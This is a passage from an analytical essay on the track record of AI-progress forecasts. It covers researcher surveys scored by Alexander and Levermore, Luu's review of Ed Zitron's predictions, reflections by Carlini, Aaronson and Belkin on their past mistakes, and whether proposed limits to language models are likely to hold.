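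| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected six milestones too early and six too late, so they had no clear bias. Those surveyed in 2022 did much worse. He counted nine milestones that AI had since met or had already met, and all nine came earlier than forecast. That doesn't by itself show a bias, because every forecast date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. But for eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed so soon.

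AI had met three of the nine, including poker, before the survey began. That might have confused people who assumed the questions were about something harder. But ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met another five, which the researchers had predicted would take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that people are partly answering a different question, about how hard a task sounds. If people always answer "six years" for a fairly hard task, their forecast date would be six years later in 2022 than in 2016, whereas it would stay the same if they held to a date. The forecast for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. The good results of 2016 may therefore be partly luck.

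The wording of the question also had a large effect. The 2023 forecast for the history essay, which Alexander calls exactly right, came from asking researchers for the year by which success had an even chance. Grace's team asked other researchers how likely success was by given years, and their answers tended to be more pessimistic. The team averaged the two and published 2026, which was three years too late.

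The effect was even larger for human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give them a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. The first date had moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

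Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts more formally. He judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, while the researchers' answers had implied about nine by then. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if AI met the milestone and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as distant, or closer by the same factor.

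This sounds better than it is. Nine milestones out of 32 is 28%, and someone who had given each milestone the same 28% chance would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22.

The researchers predicted fairly well how many milestones AI would reach, but did little better than this flat forecast at predicting which ones. Levermore rounded their probabilities, which put them at a slight disadvantage, and he points out that shuffling their forecasts at random gave a much worse score of 0.31. He also found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The researchers may have assumed that folding laundry would be easier for machines than writing an essay on the whaling industry, one of the survey's examples, because most people find it easier.

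Even when the wording was fixed, people could disagree about whether a milestone had been met. Alexander counted the history essay as met, but Levermore did not. Alexander also marked two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as met in one of his tables and unmet in another.

Whether a forecast about mathematics was wrong can depend on a few words in the survey question. In 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Solutions to two of those problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, arrived within about three years. But the 2016 survey asked when AI would routinely and autonomously prove publishable theorems, "including generating the theorems to prove", and the published estimate was 43 years. In 2026 people chose the problems, so AI hasn't clearly met that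 milestone.

Such surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. If so, the average researcher's forecasts for text and mathematics would have been even further out.

More recent panels have also set several dates too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In the institute's later survey, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours in May, before the survey finished. But the errors don't always go this way. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast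 how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in 2025 were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

### Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Surveys average many people's views and leave out their reasons. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reviewed the predictions of a single writer, whom he describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Luu had seen a Reddit post listing Zitron's failures and suspected that it might have picked the worst. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that favoured neither right nor wrong ones, and read the articles it linked to.

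Luu then removed unfalsifiable predictions and some that could hardly fail. For instance, Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit post counted this as a failure because OpenAI survived, but the prediction was correct because OpenAI did raise more money. Luu left it out because any company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. This removes a success from Zitron's record, though it would be hard to argue that the success showed any insight.

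Luu found that Zitron's remaining predictions were generally wrong, as were his reasons for them. In 2024 Zitron argued that language models would not get better at avoiding false statements, and that AI had therefore reached its ceiling. Luu replies that few people were using the existing ways to reduce errors, such as running a model's code repeatedly until it passed its tests. Like other sceptics, Zitron had assumed that the method would stay the same. He also called Meta a dying company in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025.

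Zitron's defenders often say he is just early. That could be true of a prediction that AI companies will collapse, but not of a prediction that models would not improve after 2024, because they did. Zitron wrote that attaching dates to predictions wasn't very useful. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* highlights Luu's finding that most of his predictions made after November 2025 either can't be falsified or haven't come due.

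Luu marked the predictions himself, plainly dislikes Zitron's work, and thinks his review almost certainly contains some errors. The larger problem is that Zitron may not be representative of sceptics. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says that the surest way to build a following is to take strong positions that leave no room for doubt. If he is right, the best-known sceptics will tend to be overconfident, and their failures won't show much about the others.

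### People who reviewed their own mistakes

People who admit a mistake can say which premise they gave up. Carlini reviewed his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about language models. He had thought of them as toys, even after GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM. He had assumed that a system trained to predict the next token would stop making sense after a few paragraphs. He had also been fairly sure that such training would not produce an internal model of the world, and that the systems would therefore remain simple statistical predictors.

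Events directly refuted the assumption about paragraphs but only partly refuted the other. Models became far more capable than Carlini expected, but their answers alone don't show whether they contain a model of the world. Carlini was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, which could have made him favourable to the technology, though he also takes seriously the possibility that progress will stall.

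Aaronson's mistake was different, because he had never argued that AI would fail. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that it could plausibly take thousands of years. He described his uncertainty as "in the exponent". Taken literally, this implies a substantial chance of rapid progress. If the wait was equally likely to be 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000, there was a 25% chance of superhuman AI within ten years, which is too high to ignore.

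Aaronson now thinks he put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, and not on those who predicted none. He concludes that nobody should use ignorance as an excuse to assume things will stay roughly the same.

Aaronson does not think he should have seen language models coming. Even with hindsight, he knows of no principle he could have used to foresee them, since researchers still can't explain deep learning well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which model size. Yudkowsky had expected rapid progress, but from a revolutionary new idea rather than larger neural networks. In 2014, Aaronson did think that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed experts had a good reason for not trying. That looks like a missed clue now, but other ideas that seemed just as plausible in 2014 probably led nowhere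 and have been forgotten.

Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, gave up a more technical premise. In a comment on Aaronson's post, he wrote that researchers in 2010 thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested the progress AI has since made would be impossible in the foreseeable future with any method. He now believes they overestimated both their grasp of the theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

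### Whether the next limit could be real

The failure of earlier arguments can't refute a new one. An imaginary limit looks just like a real one until AI crosses it. Suppose sceptics have proposed ten limits, five of which are real, and AI has crossed four of the others. The record will contain four refuted arguments and no confirmed ones, even though half of the proposed limits are real.

Carlini asks what kind of reason supports a claimed limit. Physical laws explain why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers or using hot-air balloons. He knows of no such law for language models. Instead, people draw a line that they think models won't cross, and when a model crosses it they draw another. The mathematical proof about single-layer perceptrons is like a physical law, in that it would still hold if every other sceptical argument had failed. A sceptic who has no such law or proof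 needs to explain why their line is more likely to hold than the previous one.

A limit doesn't have to be a law of nature. People stopped going to the moon after 1972 because governments stopped paying for it, and AI companies could also run short of money, data or computing power. Carlini still believes that something fundamental will eventually prevent language models from improving exponentially, but he says he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. He is also unsure who has the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do everything surely has to defend that promise, but after a trend has held over six powers of ten, someone who expects it to stop may also have to explain why.

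He recommends that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit name in advance the least impressive specific result that would change their mind, because a solution to P versus NP would impress almost anybody. Some of the possible limits he suggested in March 2025 had already been partly overcome, such as that models can't reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. He thought the hardest to overcome might be that models can't generate new knowledge, and he warned that this was hard to state exactly, since new ideas are usually old ones applied to a different problem. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture by applying known number theory to geometry. A sceptic would have had to concede if they had written down "an open problem that experts have tried and failed to solve", but not if they had written only "something really new".

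Carlini also offered to write a paper with anyone who could devise problems that people find trivial and who was confident that no model would solve them in the near future. He gave the models a 70% chance of solving them within a year or two. He would also become much more sceptical of the optimistic case, that language models would help to build better ones, if nobody showed within a year or two how to train a new generation of models on the output of the current one.
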